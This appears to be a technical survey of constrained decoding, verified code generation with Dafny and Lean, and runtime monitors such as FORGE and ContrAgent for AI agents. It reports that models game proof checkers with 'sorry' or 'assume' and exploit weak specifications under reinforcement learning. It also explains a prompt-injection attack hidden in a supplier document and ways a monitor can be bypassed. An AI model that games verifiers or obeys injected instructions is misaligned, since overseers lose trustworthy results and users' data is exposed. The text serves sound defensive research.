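Nguyen and colleagues ran eleven open models of up to 32 billion parameters with matched prompts and counted unreadable answers as wrong. In their comparisons on school maths and on joining the last letters of names, enforcement with a restricted answer type did at least as well as no enforcement. On the maths problems, enforcement raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 42.1% to 71.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from the share of readable outputs rising from 58.7% to almost 100%. About 72% of the readable outputs were right in both cases.

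A mask that encodes something about the task can also correct an answer. When asked to join the last letters of "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca", a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya". A rule requiring exactly four letters changed the answer to "oyaa". Adding that rule raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on such tasks from 53.6% to 71.0%, while enforcing JSON alone had made no difference.

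Other results fit the proof. Li and colleagues had models fill in records for 100 JSON schemas. Every model got the most records exactly right with each schema's own grammar, fewer with a general JSON grammar, and the fewest with no grammar. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Enforcement made every output valid and raised content accuracy for all but the largest model, which already had a perfect score. XGrammar, for example, raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 0.771 to 0.986. A typical fix changed a price from the text "4.98" to the number 4.98.

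Chavan's test has only 14 handmade tasks, so one failure shifts the validity rate by seven points. Enforcing the format could not add a step that the model left out. When a task required a web search and an email, Qwen3-0.6B requested only the search, and the schema accepted the incomplete answer. Llama 3.2 1B requested both and got full marks, although the body of its email was only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

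The largest contrary result for a model of around 8 billion parameters comes from *Inference for Reasoning Models*. On 200 school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.9% in free text, 80.5% when the prompt requested JSON and 55.2% when the software enforced it. Enforcing JSON rather than only requesting it lowered the score by 25.3 points, compared with 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B. The book concludes that the decoder causes the loss, which is the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found on average.

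The loss is consistent with the proof only if at least a quarter of the requested outputs fell outside the enforced grammar and the scorer still accepted them. That is plausible, since 41% of the outputs from the closely related Llama 3 8B were unreadable in Nguyen and colleagues' test. Their schema had a field for reasoning, and Llama 3 scored 71.8% with it. Llama-3.1 may have lost 25 points because its schema left no room to reason, but this is a guess, since the book's chapter does not print the schema.

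Another experiment in the same book supports the idea that the task and schema matter more than any general weakness of the model. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote commands for other software, all of its outputs were valid without enforcement and 55.5% were correct. Enforcing the schema changed neither figure, as the formula predicts.

The results for very small models are harder to explain. Ray tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on simple puzzles. Enforcing a schema with only an answer field lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. Most of that apparent loss came from right answers in invalid records. When only right answers in valid records were counted, accuracy fell from 12.0% to 11.0%. But this one-point fall is an average of a gain for SmolLM2 and losses of 6.1 and 12.6 points for the two Qwen2.5 models, and the proof rules out such losses if only the mask changed.

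The conflict is clearest in Ray's calendar test of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Without enforcement, all 200 entries were valid and 91.5% were correct. With the schema enforced, all were again valid but only 48.0% were correct, and 102 of the 104 wrong entries had only the meeting's length wrong. Since all 200 outputs were valid without enforcement, the true rate of invalid outputs is probably below 1.5%. A correct mask should therefore have changed accuracy by less than two points, but accuracy fell by 43.5 points.

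Something other than the stated schema must have changed. The prompts may have differed, because the one printed in the paper does not name the six required fields, and a model would be unlikely to guess them all. The decoder may have been faulty, or it may have enforced a field order or spacing that the schema does not require, which would block many valid entries. Ray repeated the puzzle tests on a second serving engine and found similar results for the Qwen models but not for SmolLM2. That makes a fault in one engine less likely but does not identify the cause.

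In *STAGE* (2026), a grammar lowered schema validity by four points for a small model already trained to produce such records. Faults or missing features are also the most likely explanation here, because a correct mask can't turn a valid record into an invalid one. In a related run, XGrammar compiled only 798 of the 851 test schemas.

If accuracy drops when a format is enforced, an engineer can narrow down the cause by running the model at temperature zero without enforcement and checking each output against the decoder's grammar. Outputs that pass should stay the same when enforcement is on, apart from changes caused by small numerical differences between runs. If many of them change, the prompt or the decoder has changed. If many outputs fail the grammar but contain right answers, the grammar is too narrow or leaves no room for reasoning.

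### Reasoning first and formatting second

The simplest way to avoid most of these losses is to let the model finish reasoning before any format applies. Lee and colleagues tried this with two calls, one to answer the question in free text and another to put that answer into the required format. Compared with a single formatted answer, this significantly improved results for 42 of the 72 combinations of open-weight model, task and format, and worsened them for only 2.

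Turning on the models' thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before the visible answer, improved 43 combinations but worsened 11. On maths problems, formatted answers then came within about three points of free ones for all six models. Thinking did not help with writing, though. When Qwen3-32B wrote in LaTeX, it lost 6.8 points of judged quality, compared with 8.4 with thinking on and only 0.5 with two calls.

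A single call can also separate reasoning from formatting. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method in which the model writes freely until it produces its end token, and then the software enforces the format for the answer. This added fewer than 15 tokens in their experiments. On the last-letter task, Llama 3 8B scored 71.0% with this method but only 2.0% when it had to reason in a field of the JSON record. Both versions used enforcement, so the difference came from where the model reasoned and what the prompt asked for.

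Making two calls to the model roughly doubles the number of tokens. Enforcing a format adds less overhead on current software. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that a recent engine kept 79 to 95% of its normal speed while enforcing JSON output.

The second call is unnecessary if ordinary code can do the formatting. In Ray's calendar test, the model wrote entries without enforcement and a program copied their values into the required record, which kept accuracy at 91.5%. Similarly, a refund assistant could explain its decision and state an amount, and a short program could copy that amount into the payment record.

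## Type checks and proofs for generated programs

A grammar catches few of the mistakes a model makes when it writes a program instead of a record. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) had open models write functions in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. Of the compilation errors, 6% were syntax errors and 94% were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that expects text. A decoder that tracks variables and their types can prevent type errors during generation. But a program can compile and still pay out the wrong amount, and ruling that out takes a proof that covers every possible run.

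### Enforcing types during generation

Suppose a model is writing a function that tests whether a piece of text is a whole number. It has stored the converted text in a variable `num`, which holds a number, and has just written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` expects text. Mündler and colleagues compare five ways to continue:

| Next characters | Grammar | Types | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
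| `;` | Blocked | Blocked | The bracket is still open |
| `ber` | Allowed | Blocked | No variable `number` exists |
| `()` | Allowed | Blocked | A number is not a function |
| `, 10)` | Allowed | Blocked | `parseInt` would receive a number |
| `.toString()` | Allowed | Allowed | It turns the number into text |

CodeLlama 34B, an older open model from Meta, chose `, 10)`, and its program did not compile.

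An ordinary type checker checks finished programs, so it cannot tell whether a half-written call such as `parseInt(num` can still become valid. When `num` is a number, the call is wrong only if nothing follows `num`. Mündler and colleagues therefore built an automaton that reads the program character by character and records which variables exist, what types they have and which type the current position requires. A search then looks for a sequence of operations, such as reading a field or calling a function, that leads from the current type to the required one. Here, reading `.toString` on the number gives a function, and calling that function returns the text that `parseInt` needs.

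The decoder accepts a prefix only if the search finds a way to complete it, so it is sound, meaning that every program it finishes is well typed. But it covers only part of TypeScript and blocks valid programs that use other features. For models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, it more than halved compilation errors. Programs that ran out of tokens are a likely source of the remaining errors. The share of programs that worked correctly rose by only 3.5 to 5.5% in relative terms when models wrote or translated code, but by 37% when they repaired code that did not compile.

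### Rules about all possible completions

Mündler and colleagues built their automaton for one type system, while *ChopChop* lets a developer add other rules. It represents a prefix by the set of all programs the prefix could still become, then removes those that break a rule. The prefix is viable if any program remains.

Suppose the task is to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and the model has written `1+2`. The model can still reach a valid answer by adding digits to the 2, as in `1+221`. A plus sign would end the number at 2, which is even, so the decoder blocks it. Infinitely many sums start with `1+2`, but a short recursive definition can describe them all: a sum is either a number or a shorter sum plus a number. The developer writes one function that removes even numbers from this description and another that removes odd totals.

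Even when a rule is easy to check on a finished program, as with typing, no algorithm can decide in general whether a partial program can still be completed to satisfy it. ChopChop allows every well-typed program in the subset of TypeScript it supports, but also some ill-typed ones, so it can reach dead ends that Mündler and colleagues' decoder avoids.

A model can also get stuck even when the checker makes no error. In one test, CodeLlama 7B declared a variable as constant and later tried to change it. A type-constrained decoder blocks the change but cannot undo the declaration. In such cases, models often continue with legal but useless text such as blank space or comments.

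The tests used 72 small TypeScript tasks at five temperatures, which gives 360 runs per model. The table shows the percentage of runs that produced a program that compiled.

| Constraint | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 86% | 72% |
| Grammar only | 35% | 80% | 66% |
| Types, with ChopChop | 76% | 94% | 89% |
| Types, with Mündler and colleagues' decoder | 94% | 98% | 96% |

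The grammar made results worse because it covered only a small part of TypeScript and repeatedly blocked code that used the rest. Mündler and colleagues' decoder covers more of the language, which explains most of its lead. ChopChop's checks added 107 to 173 milliseconds per token to the 81 milliseconds that CodeLlama 13B needs without them.

In a second experiment, the models had to rewrite formulas in a small language without changing what they compute. ChopChop collected the programs reachable from the original through rules such as x + y = y + x, and allowed only those. With this constraint, 124 of 150 runs gave an equivalent program, compared with 39 with a grammar and 26 with no constraint. The grammar also allowed English prose, because a run of words parses as a series of function calls. A sentence beginning "Here is an equivalent refactored version" therefore counted as a valid program.

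### Legal steps that lead nowhere

Some rules depend on a state that changes with every step. *SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026) handles these by attaching logical conditions to grammar rules. An ordinary grammar can require some a's, then some b's, then some c's, but cannot require equal numbers of each. With these conditions, each part of the grammar counts its own letters, and the top rule rejects the text if the counts differ. The decoder keeps every partial parse that fits the text so far. For each candidate token, a logic solver tests whether the token can extend at least one of these parses without breaking a condition. In the worst case, this takes exponential time.

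One test of the method used Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks under rules such as having to be empty before it picks up a block. On 50 puzzles, Llama 3.2 1B wrote no legal plans without constraints. With constraints, all its plans were legal, but only 6% reached the goal. A plan can follow every rule and still miss the goal, for example by picking up the same block and putting it down again.

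SEM-CTRL adds a tree search that tries many legal continuations and scores each by its estimated distance from the goal. This raised the small model's success rate to 76%, compared with 12% for the same search without the rules. The distance estimates come from conventional planning software, so the 76% reflects the planning ability of the whole system, not just the model.

### A verified refund function

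Types can ensure that a refund function returns a number, but usually not that the number is at most what the customer paid. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide this for every function. But a model can write a proof for a particular function, and software can check the proof. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "vericoding" for generating code together with a proof that it meets a formal specification.

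Such a specification usually has a precondition, which must hold when the function starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it ends. Logicians write {P} C {Q} to mean that if P holds before the code C runs, Q holds afterwards.

The following function is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It goes through a list of refund requests for one order and approves each request that keeps the total refunded within the amount paid. Amounts are in cents, and `nat` means a non-negative whole number.

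```
method Approve(paid: nat, already: nat, requests: seq<nat>)
  returns (total: nat)
  requires already <= paid
  ensures total <= paid
{
  total := already;
  var i: nat := 0;
  while i < |requests|
    invariant total <= paid
  {
    if total + requests[i] <= paid {
      total := total + requests[i];
    }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

For a €40 order with €15 already refunded and requests for €20, €10 and €5, the total rises to €35, stays there because €10 is too much, and then rises to €40. That is one run. The proof covers all of them:

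1. The `requires` line is the precondition: earlier refunds do not exceed the payment. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which is the shop's history rule.
2. The first line of the body sets the total to the amount already refunded. By the precondition, this is at most the amount paid.
3. The list can have any length, so Dafny cannot try every case. It relies on the `invariant` line instead. A loop invariant is a condition that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. Step 2 shows that it holds at the start.
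4. Dafny then considers an arbitrary pass and assumes that the invariant held before it. If the request fits, the `if` line has just tested that the new total is at most the amount paid. If it does not fit, the total stays the same. Either way, the invariant still holds.
5. Each pass increases `i` by one, so the number of requests left falls until the loop ends. Because the loop runs only while `i` is less than the length of the list, the program never reads past the end of the list.
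6. When the loop ends, the invariant still holds, and here it is identical to the postcondition.

Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, give the general rule behind steps 3 to 6. For an invariant I, a loop condition B and a loop body C:

if {I and B} C {I}, then {I} while B do C {I and not B}.

If a model left out the `if` test, Dafny would reject the program because the total could exceed the payment. It would also reject the program if the model left out the `invariant` line, although the code would still be correct. The verifier is sound but incomplete, so a failed proof does not mean the program is wrong.

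Most invariants are harder to find than this one. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that reverses the digits of a number. After one pass of the loop on 123, the digits 12 remain and the result so far is 3. The useful invariant is that continuing from the current pair of numbers gives the correct final answer. Claude Opus 5.5 found it and wrote about 150 lines of proof in two minutes.

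### Checking a proof written by a model

Users don't have to trust the model that wrote a proof, because a program can check the proof mechanically, even if finding it took a long search. Similarly, it is easy to check whether a bit string satisfies a formula but hard to find one that does. The checker rejects an invalid proof whether the model made a mistake or an attacker manipulated the model, and the model can then try again.

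Verification tools differ in how much of the proof they automate. Dafny and Verus (for Rust) turn the program and its annotations into logical formulas and pass them to an automatic solver. The programmer supplies invariants and hints, and the solver fills in the routine steps. In Lean, the author must supply the proof, although commands called tactics generate parts of it. A small program called the kernel then checks every step.

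Gloeckle and colleagues point out that a solver gives little indication of what is missing when it fails. Lean shows the exact statement left to prove, but the proof's author has to do more of the work. Their system runs a solver first, then has models prove the remaining statements in Lean.

### What still has to be trusted

Relying on a checked proof means trusting the checker, among other things, instead of the model. For Lean, the checker is mainly the kernel, and anyone can recheck a proof using only its file. For Dafny and Verus, it includes the solver and the software that produces the solver's formulas. Serbanuta and colleagues note that nobody can recheck a Verus verdict outside Verus.

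The proof must also contain no unproved assumptions. Lean accepts the word `sorry` in place of a missing proof, with a warning, and Dafny's `assume` command makes the verifier take a condition for granted. If that condition is contradictory, anything can be proved from it. Models use these shortcuts. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *AlgoVeri* that Dafny accepted 55.8% of the solutions from Gemini 3 Flash, but only 40.3% remained after an AI judge removed those that cheated or used a simpler algorithm than the task required.

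Serbanuta and colleagues guard against this by letting the agent fill in only the proof. The theorem must match the original byte for byte, and Lean must report no axioms (statements accepted without proof) beyond its three standard ones. They then recheck every accepted proof in a fresh copy of the project.

The program that runs must also match the one in the proof, but translation, compilers and hardware can all introduce errors. Serbanuta and colleagues translate Rust code into Lean and prove theorems about the translation, so a translation error could make a proof meaningless. They compared the Rust and Lean versions on 19,555 test cases and found no differences. The Dafny system in *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) tests each verified component on examples from the task description before Dafny converts it to Python or Rust.

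A proof may also simplify how computers calculate. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) replaces Rust's floating-point numbers, which are rounded, with exact ones to make the mathematics easier. In exact arithmetic 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, but in ordinary computer arithmetic it is slightly more. A rule can therefore hold for the exact version and fail in the real program.

The refund function depends on a reliable ledger for the value of `already`, and its proof does not stop two copies of the function from approving refunds for the same order at once. The specification is also weak, because a function that approves nothing and returns `already` satisfies it too. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded models for writing programs that Dafny accepted. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models learned to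 exploit weak specifications like this one.

### Success rates from 2025 to late 2026

Before language models, proofs took too much effort for most software. Tan gives three to ten lines of proof per line of code as typical. The effort required has fallen quickly, but published success rates are hard to compare because the tasks and the number of attempts differ.

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications, many for short functions, and usually allowed five attempts. Zhao and colleagues wrote matching specifications in all three languages for 77 textbook algorithms. Gloeckle and colleagues used Verina, a set of 189 programming tasks. *P³* (2026) tested agents that plan a program and its proof together. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) moved from single functions to 43 software repositories. In the two most recent tests, the code already existed and the models had to write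 only the proofs.

| Published | Test | Model | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark | Off-the-shelf models | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean |
| 2026 | AlgoVeri | GPT-5.3 Codex | 43% in Dafny, 12% in Verus, 12% in Lean |
| April 2026 | WybeCoder on Verina | Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% in Lean |
| August 2026 | P³ on AlgoVeri's tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% in Lean |
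| August 2026 | Vero | GPT-5.5 | 27 of 43 repositories in Lean |
| October 2026 | VeriContest, proofs only | Claude Opus 5.5 | All 1,007 problems in Lean |
| November 2026 | AutoSpec, proofs only | Claude Opus 5.5 | 73% in Lean |

The WybeCoder figure includes tasks that the system proved to be impossible. Some Verina specifications contain a formula that computes the answer, so a model could copy it and have almost nothing to prove. Gloeckle and colleagues therefore required programs to compute the answer with loops and used a language model to enforce this.

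AlgoVeri's Lean tasks allow the closest comparison over time. If we count every solution that Lean accepted, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 23% of the tasks in eight rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 later solved 39% as an ordinary agent and 48% with P³'s planning.

The improvement on VeriContest, a set of competition problems, is larger. When other researchers published the set in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, proved 14% of the problems in Verus at the first attempt. By October, Opus 5.5 had proved all of them in Lean. A typical proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Serbanuta and colleagues work at Asymptotic, which makes the verifier they used.

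Feedback to the model accounts for part of the jump. Opus 5.5 could submit each Lean proof up to 40 times but never needed more than seven. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran it in Verus on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, and it solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The known Verus proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen them during training, but no Lean proofs of these problems existed.

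The same model did worse on AutoSpec's 159 Rust programs. It proved 89% of the smaller ones, which average 87 lines, and 50% of the larger ones, which average 289. Proving these specifications takes more mathematics, and Opus 5.5 could make only 100 tool calls per program. GPT-6 Sol, which proved nearly all of a ten-theorem sample from VeriContest, proved only 19% here. Loops and recursion were again the hardest parts, and the largest tenth of the theorems contained almost half of all proof steps.

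Some failures came from unfamiliarity with the tools. When Li and Wang gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a file with general advice, proof templates and a guide to the verification library, the number of programs it proved rose from 17 to 51. It still proved none of the 34 programs about graphs (networks of connected points).

Models do much worse when they also have to write the specification. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92% of problems and an acceptable specification for 48%, but produced code, specification and proof together for only 5%. In *VeriBench*, by Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, agents translated Python programs into Lean and decided for themselves what to prove. No agent scored above 0.11 out of 1 for how well its theorems covered the reference theorems.

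### Why success depends on the language

The 2025 figures come from a different mix of tasks in each language, so Dafny's threefold lead over Lean may partly reflect the tasks. On AlgoVeri, which uses matching specifications across the three languages, Gemini 3 Flash still did best in Dafny, with a success rate of 40%, compared with 25% in Verus and 8% in Lean.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the different mistakes models make in each language. In Dafny, models usually wrote valid code, so the error messages were about its logic, and Gemini's success rate nearly tripled over 15 rounds of repair. Verus adds Rust's strict memory rules, and models often got stuck on code that Verus could not parse. In Lean, models had to find the proof steps themselves and sometimes used tactics or theorems that do not exist.

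These obstacles matter less for newer models, and writing out the proof steps no longer limits the strongest ones. Opus 5.5 attempted 47 of the 50 long VeriContest problems in both Lean and Verus. It proved all 47 in Lean and failed on at most one in Verus. This does not show that Lean is easier, because the Lean agents had more tools and worked examples.

### From single functions to whole repositories

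A repository contains many functions that depend on one another. In one Vero example, a small bank has functions for creating an account, checking whether it exists and reading its balance. One specification requires that if an account does not yet exist, creating it gives it a balance of zero. Any proof of this involves all three functions, so a change to one can break proofs about the others.

Ye and colleagues gave agents 90 minutes per repository to write the code and prove every specification. GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting proved 87.3% of the 2,705 specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories, while Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.

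The average repository has 63 specifications. If each had an independent 87.3% chance of success, an agent would complete a repository of that size about once in 5,000 tries. GPT-5.5 did far better because its failures clustered. Of the 16 repositories it left unfinished, nine had more than ten unproved specifications. Ye and colleagues found that these specifications typically depended on the same few missing invariants.

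The successful runs built up a stock of intermediate theorems, called lemmas, that many proofs could use. In 80 of the 82 completed runs across all models, at least two specifications shared a lemma. Specifications that needed long chains of lemmas tended to be harder to prove. Specifications that needed no lemmas in one successful GPT-5.5 run had an 80 to 84% success rate in the other runs, compared with 39 to 51% for those that needed a chain of four or more.

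Agents that write the code can also make it easier to prove. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. It then proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the original code. But agents rarely went back to change the code when they got stuck on a proof. Most settled on an implementation in the first half of the run and spent the remaining time on proofs.

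## Enforcing rules on the actions of AI agents

A proof can cover every run of a refund function because the function's code exists before it runs. An agent has no such code because it chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, and a customer's message can change what it does next. But software called a runtime monitor can still check each action just before it takes effect. The monitor treats the model as a black box, so it blocks a bad refund whether the agent misread the policy or was tricked.

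### From a proposed call to a verdict

To pay a refund, the shop's assistant writes a tool call, a structured request such as "refund €25 on order AB123456". The monitor then does four things:

1. It intercepts the call before the payment system receives it.
2. It gathers facts, such as the arguments of the call, the user's identity, the payment record and the earlier events of the session.
3. It evaluates the policy on these facts.
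4. It passes the call on, or blocks it and tells the agent why.

For the history rule, the monitor needs the amount paid and one running total per order. Suppose the customer paid €40 and the assistant proposes four refunds:

| Proposed refund | Refunded so far | Total if paid | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| €25 | €0 | €25 | Allow |
| €25 | €25 | €50 | Block |
| €15 | €25 | €40 | Allow |
| €1 | €40 | €41 | Block |

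As in the Dafny function, the total can never exceed €40. But the monitor now performs the `if` test, so nobody has to prove anything about the model.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a process and stop it. Such a monitor observes only the current run up to the present, so it has to evaluate each run on its own. It cannot allow a violation that a later step might repair, because the run might end first. It also has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, so such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

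A monitor that can only stop the assistant can enforce the history rule, but not the rule "A customer who is owed a refund eventually receives it", because stopping the assistant never makes it pay. In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except serving the customer, but it cannot make the seller provide the service.

Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. A monitor can detect that a refund has missed its 14-day deadline, but it cannot prevent this, because the deadline will still pass if the monitor stops the assistant.

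Secrecy is also difficult to enforce because the monitor observes only what the agent wrote, while whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "send no messages after reading a file", but this also blocks harmless messages.

Monitors can enforce more rules if they can also change the sequence of actions. *Edit Automata* describes monitors that suppress actions or insert new ones, and *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that these can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose the shop wants a written reason in its records for every refund, and the assistant writes the reason after requesting the refund. The monitor can hold the refund back, let the assistant carry on as if it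 had gone through, and release both the refund and the reason once the reason arrives, so that no refund is paid without one.

This approach works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a rule exactly when it keeps reaching points where the actions so far satisfy the rule. The approach can fail when refunds overlap. If the assistant always requests the next refund before explaining the previous one, every refund eventually gets its explanation, but after the first request at least one is always missing. A monitor that has to keep the actions in their original order would therefore wait forever.

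Holding an action back also fails when the agent needs its real result. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot hold back an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether the email should be sent. This is a serious limit for agents because they make many tool calls to see what comes back.

### Datalog rules and a graph of influences

Some policies depend on what influenced an action. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary, but the document contains a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outsider. This attack is known as prompt injection. Emailing an outsider and reading a confidential file may each be fine, but an email to an outsider is dangerous if it depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file.

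FORGE, a monitor that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present, can express this. It records each message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, and draws an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. A model reads its conversation history before it writes, so each new message depends on everything in that history. The policy is a set of rules in Datalog, a language from database research. A simplified version of the rule against leaks looks like this:

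```
Tainted(x) :- Untrusted(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
Secret(x)  :- Confidential(x).
Secret(x)  :- DependsOn(x, y), Secret(y).
Deny(x)    :- ExternalEmail(x), Tainted(x), Secret(x).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The second line refers to itself, so the label "tainted" spreads along a chain of influences of any length. If the email depends on both the supplier's document and a confidential file, the rules give it both labels, and the last line denies the email.

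Evaluation of such rules always ends, because plain Datalog can combine the items in its database but cannot create new ones. With n items, a relation between k of them can hold in at most nᵏ ways. The evaluator works in rounds, adding facts and never removing any, and stops when a round adds nothing. For 1,000 events, the rules above can add at most 3,000 facts, 1,000 each for `Tainted`, `Secret` and `Deny`. Because the policy fixes k, evaluation time grows only polynomially with the number of facts. Rules may also contain "not", as in "deny if there is no approval", provided the evaluator can work out all approvals before it applies the rule.

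FORGE also lets rules call outside functions, for example to search a text. The argument above does not cover these. A function may run forever, and a rule that keeps adding one to a number would never run out of new items. The refund rule needs arithmetic, but only for a comparison:

```
Allow(a) :- Refund(a, order, amount),
            Paid(order, paid),
            RefundedSoFar(order, total),
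            amount > 0, total + amount <= paid.
```

FORGE blocks an action if the rules yield `Deny`. Otherwise it allows the action if they yield `Allow`, and if they yield neither, it applies a default the developer has chosen. If the default is to block, a refund with no payment record is blocked, because the `Allow` rule has no payment to compare it with. If the shop instead wrote a `Deny` rule for excessive refunds and allowed everything else, the missing record would let the refund through.

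### FORGE's effect on attacks and completed tasks

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a collection of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in tool results. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They ran each setting five times, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs each time. In the results below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

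| Added protection | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A language model preselects the tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with a strict information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with a provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The strict policy forbids any consequential action once the agent has untrusted content in its context. This prevents the agent from completing most tasks, because users often ask it to read such content and act on it. The provenance policy checks, for each action, whether the user asked for its effect and where its target came from. Agents complete nearly twice as many tasks under this policy as under the strict one, but their completion rate is still 21 percentage points lower than with no added protection and 11 points lower than with preselected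 tools.

AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even though FORGE blocked the harmful call. Excluding these, the attack success rate for the provenance policy falls to 0.2%. The remaining attacks affected the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check.

The FORGE monitor made customer service agents more successful on average. τ²-Bench simulates customers who want to change or cancel bookings and orders, and the agent must follow a long written policy. Palumbo and colleagues translated the policy into Datalog and also left it in the prompt. Averaged over three models from late 2025 and early 2026, the success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on shop tasks. Most of the airline gain came from tasks in which FORGE blocked at least one call. An agent that breaks a rule there often fails the task, and the message that comes with a block lets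 it correct itself. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on airline tasks with the monitor than without it.

Speed is not an obstacle. With 32 agents running at once, the median wait for a verdict was 0.72 milliseconds.

### Three conditions for the guarantee

FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy denies it, provided that every action passes through the monitor, the recorded facts are true and the policy is right.

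FORGE intercepts tool calls in several agent frameworks and web requests made through two common libraries. Code that opens a network connection in some other way bypasses it. Schneider raised the same problem for ordinary programs, pointing out that a rule against sending messages works only if the monitor knows every way to send one. The agent must also be unable to change the monitor or its policy.

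Errors in the facts can lead FORGE to block a harmless action because the graph contains an influence that did not exist, or to allow a harmful one because an influence is missing. FORGE waits to check an action until the graph includes everything recorded as leading up to it.

FORGE enforces whatever rules it receives, including any mistakes that people or models made when translating a written policy into those rules.

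### Facts that change after the check

A fact that the monitor has checked can become false before the action takes effect. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied this with 16 database operations, such as restarting a job or granting someone a role. They had another program change the data at the worst possible moment. When the software checked a condition and then wrote to the database in a separate step, 45.5% of trials ended in an unsafe write.

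A common remedy is to give each record a version number that goes up with every change, and cancel the write if that number has changed. This prevented every unsafe write in the main test, but it also blocked 80% of the actions that remained safe despite a change. In the shop, a colleague could block a valid refund by adding a note to the order.

Testing the actual safety condition in the same database command as the write also prevented every unsafe write, and blocked none of the safe ones. The shop's command would be "add €25 to this order's refunded total if the result is at most the amount paid". However, the condition has to cover every hazard. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their conditions did not cover, and none was prevented.

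Version numbers had another weakness when the software took them from the model's request. The models sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version, and 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, compared with none when the software used a number it had recorded itself.

### Rules about what must happen next

FORGE's policies can require that something happened before an action, such as an approval before a refund. They have no direct way to require something afterwards. Temporal logic does, because it has operators for "always", "next" and "eventually". The rule that every refund needs a confirmation to the customer becomes

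always (refund → eventually confirmation).

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) introduces ContrAgent, a monitor for rules on agents' actions. If an agent issues a refund without a required confirmation, ContrAgent treats the confirmation as pending, since the agent can still send it. When the session is about to end, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any pending duties, and it counts those still unfulfilled at the end as violations. It can block a forbidden call, but it cannot make the model send the confirmation.

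ContrAgent also divides each rule into an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee that the agent must meet, a pair known as an assume-guarantee contract. In the shop's case, the assumption is that the policy service supplies a valid refund limit, and the guarantee is that the agent stays within it. If the agent has approval and a limit of $42 but proposes $50, ContrAgent blocks the call because it breaks the guarantee. If the service supplies no valid limit, the report lists the failed assumption as the cause, not the agent. Before deployment, ContrAgent can also check whether contracts contradict one another.

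Neither Datalog nor temporal logic replaces the other, because Datalog can follow influence through a long chain of messages between several agents, while temporal logic is more convenient for rules about order, deadlines and unfinished duties.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on 280 customer-service tasks, some permitted by the rules and some forbidden. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Protection | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
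|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

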